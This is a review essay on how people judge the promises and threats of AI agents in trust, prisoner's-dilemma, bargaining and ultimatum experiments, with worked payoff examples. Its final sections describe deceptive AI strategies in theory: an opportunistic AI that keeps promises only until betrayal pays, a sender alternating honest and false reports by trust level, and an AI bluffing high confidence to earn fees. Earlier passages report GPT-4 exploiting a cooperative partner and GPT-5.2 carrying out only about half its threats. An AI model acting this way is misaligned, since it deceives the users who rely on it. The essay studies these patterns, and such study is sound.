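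The experiment also doesn't show that talk removed a machine penalty. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that it did, since people often defected on the silent AI and cooperated with the talking one. But no pairs of people played in silence, so we can't tell whether they would have cooperated more than 49% of the time. In a similar experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), *Negotiating cooperation under uncertainty*, pairs of people cooperated only 26% of the time without communication. Chatting once before the game raised that to 79%, a bigger gain than the AI produced. Cooperation was harder to sustain in that experiment because the computer misreported one action in ten, so the levels are not directly comparable, but low cooperation without communication is common between people too.

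It is also hard to tell which part of the chat mattered, because GPT-5.2 promised to cooperate in nearly every conversation, leaving few chats without a promise for comparison. A further experiment could separate the effect of the promise from that of the conversation by having the AI chat about something irrelevant or state its strategy in a single fixed message. The experiment used only one model and one set of instructions, so it also can't show what would happen if an AI that chatted with people turned out to be uncooperative.

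### Two readings of the same behaviour

In the March version, Anwar and Georgalos drew a much less favourable conclusion from the same chats with the AI. They argued that people cooperate with an AI but do not come to trust it as they trust one another. The conclusion changed mainly because the human comparison changed. In March, they had no human pairs of their own and used data from Dvorak and Fehrler. In the last three games, those pairs cooperated 94% of the time after a single chat and 99% of the time with a chat before every round. Cooperation with the AI stayed at about 82%, so it seemed to have stalled.

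The human pairs in the later version reached only 80% cooperation, 19 points lower than the human pairs in the first version. If the first version had compared the AI with these later pairs, people would have seemed to trust the AI about as much as each other. The 19-point gap is larger than any difference between human and AI partners within the later experiment. The misreported actions can't explain it, because they should have made cooperation harder for the group that cooperated more. It more likely comes from differences between the groups of students or in how the researchers ran the sessions.

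The March version also relied on estimates of people's strategies. The method starts with a list of possible strategies, such as always cooperating, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. It calculates how likely each participant's moves would be under each one, allowing for occasional mistakes, and then finds the mix of strategies that best fits the whole group. For the last three games, the estimates were:

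| Strategy | AI, one chat | People, one chat | AI, chat every round | People, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 21% | 19% | 12% | 71% |
| Tit-for-tat | 12% | 55% | 21% | 0% |
| Grim trigger | 49% | 26% | 22% | 13% |
| Other strategies | 18% | 0% | 45% | 17% |

Grim trigger, which never forgives a defection, may have been popular against the AI because those games had no errors, rather than because people were wary. In the games between humans, one action in ten was misreported, so a player using grim trigger would soon have ended cooperation over a defection that never happened. An unforgiving strategy therefore hurt people less in the games with the AI.

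The method is also unreliable when players rarely defect. Suppose a person and the AI both cooperate for five rounds. Always cooperating, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all predict those moves, and if the chance of a mistake is 5% a round, each gives them the same likelihood of 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The game can't distinguish between these strategies because the person never had to respond to a defection. The estimates for people who chatted with the AI before every round were unstable in this way. The estimated share who always cooperated was 40% over all seven games but 12% over the last three.

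In October, Anwar and Georgalos found nearly the opposite, using human pairs from their own experiment as the comparison. When players could chat before every round, the most common strategy was to always cooperate against the AI and to play tit-for-tat against a person. They acknowledge that the small number of defections limits how well they can tell these strategies apart.

The description of the conversations changed too. The first version described chats with the AI as more businesslike than chats between people, with fewer emotional and social messages in the single-chat condition. In the later version, where players could chat before every round, 19% of people's turns with the AI had social or emotional content, compared with 9% of their turns with another person. The researchers had changed both the comparison group and how they classified messages. For the first version, two AI models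 sorted individual messages. For the second, the researchers used a fixed program that they checked against human coders.

Neither version measured trust directly, because nobody asked participants what they expected the AI to do. A person who always cooperates may trust the AI completely, or may have worked out that cooperating is in their interest. Someone who would punish a defection may still be fully confident that the AI won't defect.

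### When there is no next round

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a person has no selfish reason to cooperate, even if they fully believe the other player's promise to do so. If talking still increases cooperation, it must either make people more willing to return cooperation or reassure those who wanted to cooperate but feared the other player wouldn't.

*People are highly cooperative with large language models* (Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov, 2025) found that communication increased cooperation with language models in one-shot games, as Anwar and Georgalos note. These games have no later rounds, so the result makes it harder to argue that people respond to an AI's words only because it can retaliate later.

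But talking does not always make people cooperate with an AI as much as they do with one another. All the AI agents in the experiment by Wang and colleagues could send messages before play. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), an earlier version of the work, reports that people cooperated as much with agents that had a fair persona as with human partners, but not with the other agents. With no next round against the same agent, a person could break a promise to a dependable machine without consequences, and the low guilt ratings in the United States suggest that some people would hardly mind doing so.

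## How do people judge whether an AI will keep its promise?

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, people rated the cooperative AI agents more trustworthy than human partners but broke more promises to the agents. People's behaviour therefore doesn't reliably show what they thought of the agents' promises.

### A partner that never broke its word

The 1,152 participants were students in three Chinese cities. Each played ten one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, with a new partner every time. The two players sent each other two messages before choosing whether to cooperate. Each earned 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the other player 10. A hundred points were worth 6 yuan.

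The AI agents differed only in a short description of their character. Cooperative agents were told to maximise their partner's payoff as well as their own, selfish agents to care only about their own, and fair agents to value both players' payoffs but put their own first. None of the descriptions included an instruction to keep or break promises.

The table gives results for the half of participants who knew whether their partner was a person or an "intelligent machine". These results come from *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, the earlier version of the work. Human experts read the messages and judged when both players had agreed to cooperate. The ratings are averages on a scale from −3 to 3.

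| Partner | Games with an agreement | Partner broke it | Participant broke it | Rated trustworthy | Rated intelligent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | about 80% | 45.2% | 45.2% | −0.59 | 0.65 |
| Fair AI | 87.5% | 9.6% | 56.8% | 1.45 | 0.50 |
| Cooperative AI | 81.1% | 0% | 68.2% | 2.42 | −0.10 |
| Selfish AI | 79.7% | 71.7% | 79.2% | −1.42 | 0.61 |

(For agreements between people, the supplement prints 75.5%, but the statistical tests beside it fit a figure of about 80%.)

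The cooperative agents kept every agreement, but their human partners broke 68.2% of theirs. Doubt about the agents can't easily explain this. Defecting in this game gains a player 10 points (0.6 yuan) if the partner cooperates and 30 points if the partner defects, so a player gains least by defecting against a partner who is certain to cooperate. At the rates in the table, breaking an agreement gained a participant an average of 10 points against a cooperative agent, 12 against a fair agent, 19 against another person and 24 against a selfish agent. Yet people kept their word most often to other people, even though breaking it gained them nearly twice as much as it did with a cooperative agent.

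At least half of the participants also gave the cooperative agents the highest possible rating for trustworthiness, and on average participants found the agents' messages clearer and more courteous than people's. They answered these questions after the last game, so some may have doubted the first agent but changed their minds after seeing one agent after another keep its word.

The cooperative agents' promises were therefore credible. Most people seem to have believed them by the end, but that wasn't enough to make people cooperate in return. The comparison with human partners is reasonably fair because both sets of sessions took place in Kunming, three weeks apart.

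### What went together with cooperation

After the games, participants estimated how often the other human participants had cooperated. They chose one of five ranges and earned 10 yuan if they were right. These estimates predicted a participant's own cooperation better than any other answer did, whether the partner was a person or an AI.

The question was about other people in the experiment, not the AI. Someone who thinks that most people cooperate with the machine may see cooperating as normal. The influence could also run the other way, since people who have defected may assume that others did the same. The 2026 article by Wang and colleagues is more careful here than the earlier version, describing these estimates as beliefs about what others do and as correlated with cooperation.

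People who had played with cooperative agents disagreed sharply about whether others would return the agents' cooperation or exploit it. People who had played with fair agents gave the highest estimates of how often others cooperated, higher even than those who had played with other people. But even among participants who gave similar estimates, between 40 and 60%, those with human partners cooperated more than those with any of the AI agents.

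Participants cooperated more with a human partner if they found the partner trustworthy and the messages clear. With an AI partner, neither rating made a detectable difference once the analysis controlled for the other answers, but participants cooperated more if they considered the AI intelligent and, to a lesser extent, fair.

Trust in an AI may still have an effect that the analysis missed. The analysis compared people who had faced the same kind of agent, and those who faced cooperative agents mostly gave similar, very high ratings. "Trustworthy", "fair", "cooperative" and "likeable" also overlap so much in meaning that their effects are hard to separate statistically.

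Participants rated the cooperative agents as the least intelligent partners and the selfish agents as about as intelligent as people. They may have seen an agent that always cooperates as naive and felt free to take advantage of it, or they may have thought less of an agent because they had just exploited it. Across all the AI partners, participants rated agents that broke more promises as slightly more intelligent, but the correlation was only 0.11.

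### Do occasional broken promises help?

People treated fair agents, which sometimes broke their word, better than cooperative agents, which never did. Wang and colleagues compared each participant's cooperation rate with how often that participant's AI partners had broken agreements. In their fitted curve, cooperation starts at about 32% for people whose partners never broke an agreement, rises to about 37% where partners broke roughly 18% of agreements, and falls to about 16% where they broke 90%.

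They connect the rise with strong reciprocity, which means being willing to cooperate but ready to stop when others don't. On this view, people respect a partner that won't let itself be exploited.

The curve can't show that breaking promises helps, because nobody assigned the broken promises at random. People whose partners never broke an agreement had mostly met cooperative agents, while people whose partners broke one or two had mostly met fair agents. The early rise therefore largely compares cooperative agents with fair ones, which also differed in what they wrote and how intelligent they seemed. People may have cooperated more with fair agents for one of those reasons, and the broken promises may have had no effect or even reduced cooperation.

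The agents may also have broken promises in reaction to people. Before choosing, each agent reviewed earlier results and considered whether to trust its new partner. Experts who read the agents' reasoning concluded that the fair agents broke promises mainly to avoid risk or an unequal outcome. This behavior fits strong reciprocity only loosely, because the partner was new in every game and had done nothing to deserve punishment.

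Location is another possible explanation. Participants who knew they were playing with fair agents were in Xi'an, while those who knew they were playing with any other kind of partner were in Kunming. One of the two groups in Xi'an was also several years older on average than the rest.

In the other half of the experiment, participants knew only that their partner might be a person or a machine. They broke 63.0% of their agreements with fair agents and 66.5% with cooperative agents, a gap that could be due to chance. Overall, they cooperated 4 percentage points more with fair agents than with cooperative ones, compared with 13 points when participants knew what their partner was.

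Human pairs in this half played in Xi'an and broke 54.5% of their agreements. The pairs in Kunming, who knew their partners were human, broke 45.2%. Either the city or the missing label could account for this difference, which is nearly as large as the gap between fair and cooperative agents that the theory of occasional breaches is meant to explain.

The claim that fair agents overcame the machine penalty calls for similar caution. Participants who knew their partner's identity cooperated 3.8 points less with fair agents than with people, with a plausible range of 5 points more to 13 points less. They also broke more of their agreements with fair agents than with people, but this made less difference to overall cooperation because they reached more agreements with the agents.

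Researchers could settle the question with an experiment that keeps the agent's character and messages the same and randomizes which agreements it breaks. Without such evidence, these results give designers no reason to make an AI less reliable. Designers also can't set the rate of broken promises just by describing a character. In simulations reported in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, GPT-4 agents given a description of a fair player broke 3.8% of their agreements with other AI agents, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents given the same description broke 18.7%.

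### When a machine gives its word

The agents in that experiment promised to cooperate in most games, so we can't tell from the results what effect the promise had. *Promises and trust in human–robot interaction* (Cominelli, Feri and colleagues, 2021) compared partners that made a promise with partners that didn't. Each of the 162 participants, students in Pisa, sat facing a humanoid robot with a realistic woman's face, a box with a loudspeaker, or an actress who kept her face still.

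The students played Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game, with the payoffs in euros. The partner spoke one of eight sentences, chosen at random. Four were promises to roll the die, such as "Choose In and I will Roll. You have my word", and the other four, such as "Good luck!", contained no promise. A student interested only in money should choose In if the chance of a roll is above 50%, and otherwise stay out for a sure 5 euros.

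| Partner | Entered after no promise | Entered after a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | 76% | 84% |
| Loudspeaker box | 74% | 79% |
| Actress | 54% | 68% |

In all three cases, more students entered after a promise, but each difference could be due to chance. Students relied on the machines more than on the actress, perhaps because a person who shows no expression seems odd.

Cominelli and colleagues nevertheless concluded that a robot's promise increases trust among people who see the robot as very human-like. The evidence is weak. In that group, all 10 students who heard a promise entered, compared with 11 of the 13 who heard none, so the effect depends on the two students who stayed out. If the promise had no effect, both would be in the no-promise group 31% of the time by chance. Students also chose whether to enter before rating how human the robot seemed, and deciding to rely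 on it may have made it seem more human.

The machines' promises in this experiment did not predict their moves. Each machine spoke a random sentence and later chose its move according to a "mood" that its program calculated from the student's behaviour. Any student who ignored the promise was therefore right to do so, but could not have known this from the conversation. On the final questionnaire, students had to guess what their partner had chosen. Those guesses could show whether a promise changed what people expected of a machine, but the article doesn't report them.

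### A person's promise in an AI's words

Sometimes an AI writes a promise that a person must keep, as when someone asks ChatGPT to draft a reassuring message. The recipient then has to judge the person's intentions, because the AI isn't playing the game. The AI's involvement can still affect that judgment if it makes promises easier to send or suggests that the sender doesn't mean them.

*Trust in times of AI* (Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues, 2023) studied this with 1,082 people in an online version of the same trust game. In one condition, the second player (the sender) could write a message to the first player (the receiver). In another, the sender could either write a message or pick one of five promises written by ChatGPT. Receivers knew that senders had this option, but not whether the message they received was one of ChatGPT's.

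The researchers had first shown messages written by people and by ChatGPT to 99 other people, who couldn't reliably tell the two apart. The researchers then used five promises that at least half of their readers had taken for human writing.

| | Own messages only | ChatGPT promises also available |
|---|---|---|
| Senders who promised to roll | 56% | 82% |
| Receivers who entered after a promise | 62% | 57% |
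| Receivers who entered without a promise | 49% | 27% |
| Senders who kept their promise | 79% | 78% |
| Senders who rolled without having promised | 49% | 64% |
| Receivers who entered, overall | 56% | 51% |

Senders made many more promises when they could pick one from a list, and only about one in ten of those who promised wrote the promise themselves. They kept ready-made promises as often as their own, about 78% of the time. This surprised the researchers, who had expected less trustworthy people to prefer an AI's words because they might feel less guilty about breaking a promise they hadn't written.

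Bogliacino and colleagues conclude that receivers believed promises less when ChatGPT might have written them. The results are consistent with this but don't establish it. The share of receivers who entered fell from 62% to 57%, which could easily be due to chance. Receivers also put the chance that a sender would keep a promise at 57% when ChatGPT's promises were available and 63% when they weren't, a difference with a p-value of 0.058. These estimates are rough because receivers earned nothing for accuracy and the published instructions confusingly asked them to guess an average guess. In both conditions, people underestimated how many senders would keep their promises.

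The ready-made promises more clearly reduced how much receivers could learn from a promise. When senders wrote their own messages, 66% of all senders and 79% of those who promised rolled, so a promise should have raised a receiver's forecast by 13 percentage points. When ChatGPT's promises were available, the figures were 76% and 78%, so a promise should have raised the forecast by only about 2 points. Almost everyone was now promising, including people who might otherwise have said something vaguer.

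Receivers did not adjust accordingly. With human messages only, a promise raised the share of receivers who entered by 13 percentage points. With ChatGPT's promises available, the difference was 30 points, mainly because receivers became very suspicious of senders who didn't promise. Only 27% of receivers entered when the sender made no promise, although 64% of those senders rolled. Just 33 senders made no promise in that condition, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the suspicion is understandable because failing to make a promise that takes a single click may look like a warning.

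Overall, about as many receivers entered when ChatGPT's promises were available as when they weren't. Promises were more common but perhaps slightly less persuasive, and receivers punished silence more heavily. The experiment can't show what would happen if a label revealed that an AI had written a particular promise, or whether people would believe an AI that promised to do something itself.

### What people expect of an AI

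People may draw on their general beliefs about AI when judging whether it will keep a promise. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), 100 people rated how either a typical person or an AI makes decisions, on a scale from 1 (feeling) to 9 (reason). The average rating was 4.33 for a person and 8.35 for an AI. In a further study, people played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Participants who thought they were facing an AI made choices closer to those that would maximise their own earnings, and their belief that AI relies on reason helped explain the difference.

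If people expect an AI to follow its own interests, its promise to cooperate could be more or less convincing depending on the game. They have reason to believe the promise in a stag hunt but to doubt it in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

Some people may expect an AI that can reason to cooperate. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) used a guessing game in which the player closest to a set fraction of the average guess wins. Perfectly rational players would all choose zero. Of the 11 participants who chose zero against language models, six cited the models' ability to reason. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero so that several winners could share the prize. The models made no promises, and 11 people are too few to show how common either view is.

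People may also consider whether a machine is free to do what it says. *Responsible (use of) AI* describes research by Lyons and colleagues in which a robot's statement of good intentions helped most when the robot had the greatest freedom to act on them. The paper gives the example of a rescue robot that tells a victim it wants to help, then drives past because its programming fixes its route. This cue is sensible, but people can use it only if they know what the system can do.

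People may also doubt that a machine can be bound by its word at all. In *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, Michael and Salice (2016) argue that a sense of commitment makes people more willing to rely on one another, and consider how to design robots that create it. A person might accept that an AI will probably do what it announced without feeling that either owes the other anything. This might explain why the students who found cooperative agents highly trustworthy still broke their agreements with them.

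Experiments on AI promises offer only indirect evidence of how people judge whether an AI will keep a promise. A review of trust in AI by Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguishes trust from trusting behaviour, but the experiments have mostly measured behaviour or asked for a general rating. Wang and colleagues, Cominelli and colleagues, and Anwar and Georgalos all ran experiments in which machines made promises, but none of the three reports how likely people thought the machine was to keep a promise it had just made.

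Researchers could fill this gap by asking participants how likely the AI is to cooperate, as a percentage, before and after its message, and paying them for accuracy. The change in the forecast would show how much the promise persuaded people, and comparing the second forecast with how often the AI kept its promise would show whether they were right. A stag hunt would suit this better than a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because a person who says the AI is 95% likely to keep its promise to hunt stag, but hunts hare anyway, must have some reason other than doubt.

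## Are an AI's threats credible?

Before its games with people, GPT-5.2 threatened to punish defection almost as often as it promised to cooperate. Threats need a different test from promises. When a promise works, the speaker has to give something up to keep it, whereas a threat that works never has to be carried out. If a threat fails, the speaker must either back down or impose a punishment that usually hurts both sides.

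The economist Thomas Schelling, who analysed threats in the 1950s, described a threat as an announcement that the listener's behaviour will bring a penalty. A rational listener asks whether the speaker would still want to impose the penalty after being ignored. Suppose an established shopkeeper earns 10 points while alone in a town, and a newcomer earns 4 by staying away. If the newcomer moves in, the two can share the market and earn 6 each, or fight a price war and earn 3 each. The established shopkeeper might threaten a price war to keep the newcomer out, but once the newcomer has arrived, fighting would earn the shopkeeper 3 points instead of 6. A newcomer who expects the shopkeeper to act in self-interest will therefore move in anyway. The threat is credible only if something outside those payoffs, such as anger or a reputation to protect, makes fighting worthwhile.

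### What punishment costs the punisher

Suppose that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma people played with GPT-5.2, the AI threatens to defect for the rest of the game if the person ever defects, and the person then defects. At the start of the next round, the game will last five more rounds on average, including that one. Each player earns about 85 points over those rounds if both keep defecting (17 a round), and about 150 if both go back to cooperating at once (30 a round), so punishing to the end leaves each about 65 points worse off.

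The threat can still be credible if the players can't talk. An AI that expects the person to keep defecting earns 17 points a round by defecting too, and nothing by cooperating. But if they can talk, the person can write "Sorry, let's both go back to A", and both gain by agreeing. A person who foresees this can defect, collect 7 extra points and then propose a fresh start. Talking can therefore restore cooperation, but it also weakens the threat meant to prevent defection. Game theorists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if the players would never both prefer to abandon its punishments, so an agreement enforced by permanent mutual defection is not renegotiation-proof.

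A milder threat passes it. Suppose the AI defects only until the person has cooperated once while the AI was defecting, and then goes back to cooperating. During that one round the AI earns 37 points and the person earns nothing. The expected totals from the start of the punishment are:

| What happens after the person defects | Person's total | AI's total |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect for the rest of the game | 85 | 85 |
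| Both go back to cooperating at once | 150 | 150 |
| Person cooperates while the AI defects once, then both cooperate | 120 | 157 |

The AI would lose 7 points by forgiving the person immediately, so an apology gives it no selfish reason to skip the punishment. The person earns more by accepting the punishment (120 points) than by holding out (85). A person who expects this has no reason to defect because, as with tit-for-tat earlier, defecting once yields 133 points while steady cooperation yields 150.

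GPT-5.2 more often made this milder kind of threat, announcing a version of tit-for-tat in about half of its chats. It threatened permanent punishment in 17% of its pre-game chats, but in less than 2% of its chats when it could talk before every round. Both figures may be too low because the program that sorted the messages missed some permanent threats. The difference fits the theory, since a permanent threat is harder to believe when the players will soon talk again, but there is no evidence that GPT-5.2 chose its threats for that reason.

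### How often GPT-5.2 punished

When players could chat before every round, cooperation broke down in 32% of games with the AI. People defected first in 95% of those breakdowns, so GPT-5.2 had some occasions to carry out its threats. Anwar and Georgalos found 108 cases in which a player made a threat and the partner had defected in the previous round. The player who made the threat then defected in 50% of those cases. The researchers also coded a smaller sample by hand, where the figure was 60.9% of 23 cases, too few to distinguish the rate from 50%. They conclude that threats are "largely bluff".

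The paper describes this as participants' behavior, but the figures combine people and the AI, and the AI made about 544 of the 558 threats in these chats. People made only about 14, so at least 94 of the 108 cases were the AI's. If people carried out all 14 of their threats, the AI carried out 40 of its 94, or 43%. If people carried out none, the AI carried out 54, or 57%. The result is mainly about GPT-5.2 and shows almost nothing about whether people bluff. People made threats in 11% of their pre-game chats with the AI, and never when they played with another person.

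The 50% figure may also understate how reliable the AI was. The researchers compared each message with the choice that came right after it, so the threats they counted came in the chat after a defection. Suppose the AI wrote that it would return to A now but would punish another B. If it then played A, it did what it said, but this method would apparently count its threat as a bluff. In some messages, the AI was more explicit, saying it would play B in the current round and adding, "if you play A I will return to A next round", which is the mild punishment described above.

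A separate count suggests that GPT-5.2 left some defections unpunished. When it could chat before every round, it announced tit-for-tat 436 times and followed the rule in its next choice 390 times. Because it seldom defected first, most of the 46 exceptions were probably cases in which it cooperated when the rule required it to punish a defection.

A threat that the AI carries out half the time can still deter a selfish person. Suppose the AI answers each defection by defecting in the next round with probability *q*, and otherwise cooperates. A person who defects in every round earns 37 points in the first and an average of 37 − 20*q* in each later round. With four later rounds on average, the expected total is

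37 + 4(37 − 20*q*) = 185 − 80*q*

A defector earns less than the 150 points from steady cooperation if *q*, the chance of being punished, is above about 44%. At 50%, the defector earns 145 points. So if GPT-5.2 punished about half of all defections, its threats were only just strong enough to make defecting worse than cooperating.

Without chat, GPT-5.2 punished almost every defection, for 2.4 rounds on average, and in around 60% of cases it continued until the game ended. People punished in 32 to 72% of cases, depending on the condition, and for 0.5 to 1.5 rounds on average. When players could chat before every round, Anwar and Georgalos report that punishment fell to an average of 0.85 rounds, but they do not make clear whether this figure is for the AI, people or both. People did not punish at all in 67.9% of cases in that condition. If the 0.85 figure is for the AI, chat shortened its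 punishments by about two-thirds, which would be expected if the players used it to make up.

An AI that punishes for a long time may still be forgiving. A tit-for-tat player keeps defecting as long as its partner does, and about 40% of the people who played without chat seemed to have decided always to defect. The researchers estimate that 90% of GPT-5.2's play without chat fit tit-for-tat and only 8% fit grim trigger, which never forgives. The share for grim trigger was 43% with a single chat before the game and zero with a chat before every round. The researchers warn that these estimates depend on what people did as well as on the AI. Still, the estimates suggest that a person who defected in a game without chat could usually have regained GPT-5.2's cooperation by cooperating again.

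### A model that did not forgive

GPT-4, an older model, punished defection much more harshly. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had it play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each player earned 8 points a round if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the other player got nothing. GPT-4 cooperated in every round with a program that always cooperated, but it defected in all nine remaining rounds against a program that defected only in the first.

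This looks like grim trigger, but GPT-4 gained points by punishing. Because the program kept cooperating, GPT-4 earned 90 points, compared with the 72 it would have earned by cooperating again after the first round. It also knew when the game would end, which gives a selfish player a reason to defect throughout. When the researchers told it in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round, which suggests that it was exploiting a cooperative partner as much as punishing a defection.

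GPT-4 started cooperating again when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes. One sentence in a model's instructions can therefore change whether it punishes, and a human partner may never see those instructions. The players also could not exchange messages, so GPT-4 never threatened anyone, and even certain punishment deters a partner only if the partner expects it.

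### Refusing a bad offer

In an ultimatum game, the responder's power to reject the offer and leave both players with nothing is an implicit threat. A selfish responder should accept 2 units out of 10 rather than get nothing, but people often refuse. In the online experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, participants wanted at least 4.12 of the 10 units, on average, when another person made the offer. Their willingness to lose money over an unfair offer makes the threat credible, so proposers who expect it have good reason to offer nearly half.

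People offered an average of 4.81 units when a person would decide whether to accept, and 4.53 when ChatGPT would decide on that person's behalf. ChatGPT did accept lower offers than people did, so anyone who expected its implicit threat to reject low offers to be weaker was right. People may also have offered less because they cared less about equality when an AI made the other person's decision, as participants said they did. People demanded slightly more when ChatGPT made the offer than when a person did (4.17 units compared with 4.12).

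Advice from another early model suggests the same weakness. *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns* reports that GPT-3.5 recommended refusing ultimatum offers at most 10% of the time, whereas people refused 40% of the time. The model recommended refusal more often as offers became more unfair, and it almost never recommended giving up money when the unequal split was not caused by another person. Its advice therefore somewhat resembled the human response to unfair treatment, but it recommended refusal too rarely to deter a proposer who knew this from making an unfair offer.

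### Bargaining under an AI label

People may make lower offers to a partner simply because they think it is an AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) put 2,234 people into groups of three to divide 12 points. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third, and each group played ten rounds. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but every player was a person, and nobody knew their own label.

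In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less than those labelled human (£0.73 a round compared with £0.88). When players labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, their opening proposals gave the "human" 3.3 points and the "AI" 2.4 on average. Players labelled AI were part of the final deal in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for players labelled human. Being left out of deals explained less than a third of the earnings gap, and the rest came from smaller shares in the deals that players labelled AI joined.

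The gap can't come from a difference in how AIs bargain, because no AIs took part. Opponents may have expected a player labelled AI to accept less, or felt less obliged to treat it fairly, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. In a group of three, low expectations could also be self-fulfilling. A player who refuses a poor offer needs a deal with the third player, so their threat to walk away is weaker if the third player would also offer them little. The gap didn't clearly change over the ten rounds.

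It was also about the same whether the instructions said the AI was acting independently (£0.16 a round) or on behalf of a person (£0.15), although Godazgar and colleagues could not rule out a small difference. Someone who sends an AI to bargain for them might therefore get a worse deal even if the AI bargains exactly as they would.

### Making threats against an AI less harmful

An AI that bargains on someone's behalf may also receive threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who wants Bob to leave the local market. She tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on adverts attacking his business unless he leaves. If the agent gives in, Bob loses the market. If it refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she has wasted $100 and Bob's business suffers.

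A surrogate goal is an extra goal that redirects such threats towards something harmless. Bob could instruct his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the adverts. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat would cost her just as much to carry out and would be just as likely to make the agent give in, but Bob would lose nothing if she carried it out. Unlike a commitment never to give in to threats, the surrogate goal also doesn't leave Alice worse off.

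For the surrogate goal to work, Alice has to believe that the agent will respond to threats to burn money, and Bob has a motive to pretend that it will. Even if she believes it, she has no particular reason to switch to those threats, because the original threat works equally well. Bob could give her a reason by making the agent a little less likely to give in to the original threat, but people who ignore the surrogate goal or don't understand it might then carry out that harmful threat more often.

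Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal. They prepared 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. They wanted a model with the surrogate goal to give in to the money-burning threat as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one. The simplest method was to explain the goal in the model's instructions. Another was fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples of the desired responses.

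A third method split the task into separate prompts. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money. If so, it rewrote the scenario with the ordinary threat. It then responded to the rewritten version under a new prompt that didn't mention surrogate goals. The separation matters because a model told that the burned money won't hurt its user may be less likely to give in.

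Fine-tuning produced the closest match, with the three-step method close behind, and both did much better than simple instructions. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn for other reasons, such as a bush fire, it changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, while fine-tuning changed them by about 9.

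The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were old by the time the results appeared in 2026, and the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, while others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones. The researchers therefore had to add instructions to get varied and sensible behaviour before they could test the surrogate goal. The scenarios were written texts with no real opponent, so the tests can't show whether someone in Alice's position would believe in the surrogate goal and choose the harmless threat.

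## Can a track record or an apology make an AI's word credible?

A person who deals with the same AI many times can compare what it said with what it did. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modelled how such a record builds trust. A listener must decide whether to rely on a speaker who may be a friend, who shares the listener's aims, or an enemy. An enemy can easily claim to be a friend, so only conduct can show that a speaker is reliable. Reputation can therefore keep people reliable without a binding contract, but it also gives an enemy a reason to tell the truth for a while and then lie when there is more to gain from it.

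### How a good record can mislead

In the earlier trust game, a person can settle for 30 points each or let the AI decide whether to share (70 each) or take everything (100). Suppose they play ten times, the AI promises each time to share, and the payoffs in the tenth game are ten times as large. A reliable AI keeps every promise, but an opportunistic one keeps its promises only as long as that earns it more in total.

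If an opportunist took the 100 points in the ninth game, the person would end the tenth immediately, and the AI would earn 400 points from the two games. If it shared in the ninth game and took everything in the tenth, it would earn 70 + 1,000 = 1,070. So as long as the person trusts an AI with a clean record, an opportunist will keep its first nine promises.

Nine kept promises out of nine don't show that an AI is reliable, because an opportunist would have produced the same record. If the person began by thinking it 30% likely that the AI was reliable, Bayes' rule leaves the figure at 30%. Letting the AI decide in the tenth game is then worth 210 points to the person, compared with 300 for ending the game. A common rule for estimating a rate from a short record, which doesn't account for opportunists, adds one success and one failure to the count. It gives a 10 in 11 chance (91%) that the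 AI will keep its next promise, which would make letting it decide worth about 636 points.

The record would be more informative if opportunists sometimes broke promises for small gains. If half of them broke a promise in the first nine games, a clean record would raise the chance that the AI is reliable to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 46%, just above the 43% needed to make trusting it worthwhile. The best evidence comes from promises the AI kept despite having a reason to break them, at stakes similar to those the person now faces.

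A speaker can also rebuild trust and exploit it again. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) describes a policy in which a sender reports bad news truthfully until trust reaches an upper threshold, then reports it as good news until trust falls below a lower one, when it becomes truthful again. With thresholds of 40% and 80%, a sender with a trust level of 60% would be honest if it was recovering from below 40% and deceptive if it had recently reached 80%. A listener would therefore need to know how the sender's reputation had changed as well as its current level.

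### An AI that gains by sounding confident

A person who relies on an AI's claim that it can do a task takes much the same risk as someone who relies on a promise. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task. The AI knows whether it will probably succeed and reports high or low confidence. The user can then delegate the task or do it herself, which costs more but always works. She sees how well the AI performs only if she delegates, so the tasks she does herself add nothing to its track record.

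In the two-round version, Arghal and colleagues proved that consistently honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If the user expected every AI to be honest, she would blame any failure on bad luck, so an AI could bluff without harming its reputation. If an AI's reputation is strong enough that the user would still trust it after a failure, and it cares only about fees, it bluffs on every hard task. If a single failure would lose her trust, it bluffs only some of the time, provided it values the next fee enough.

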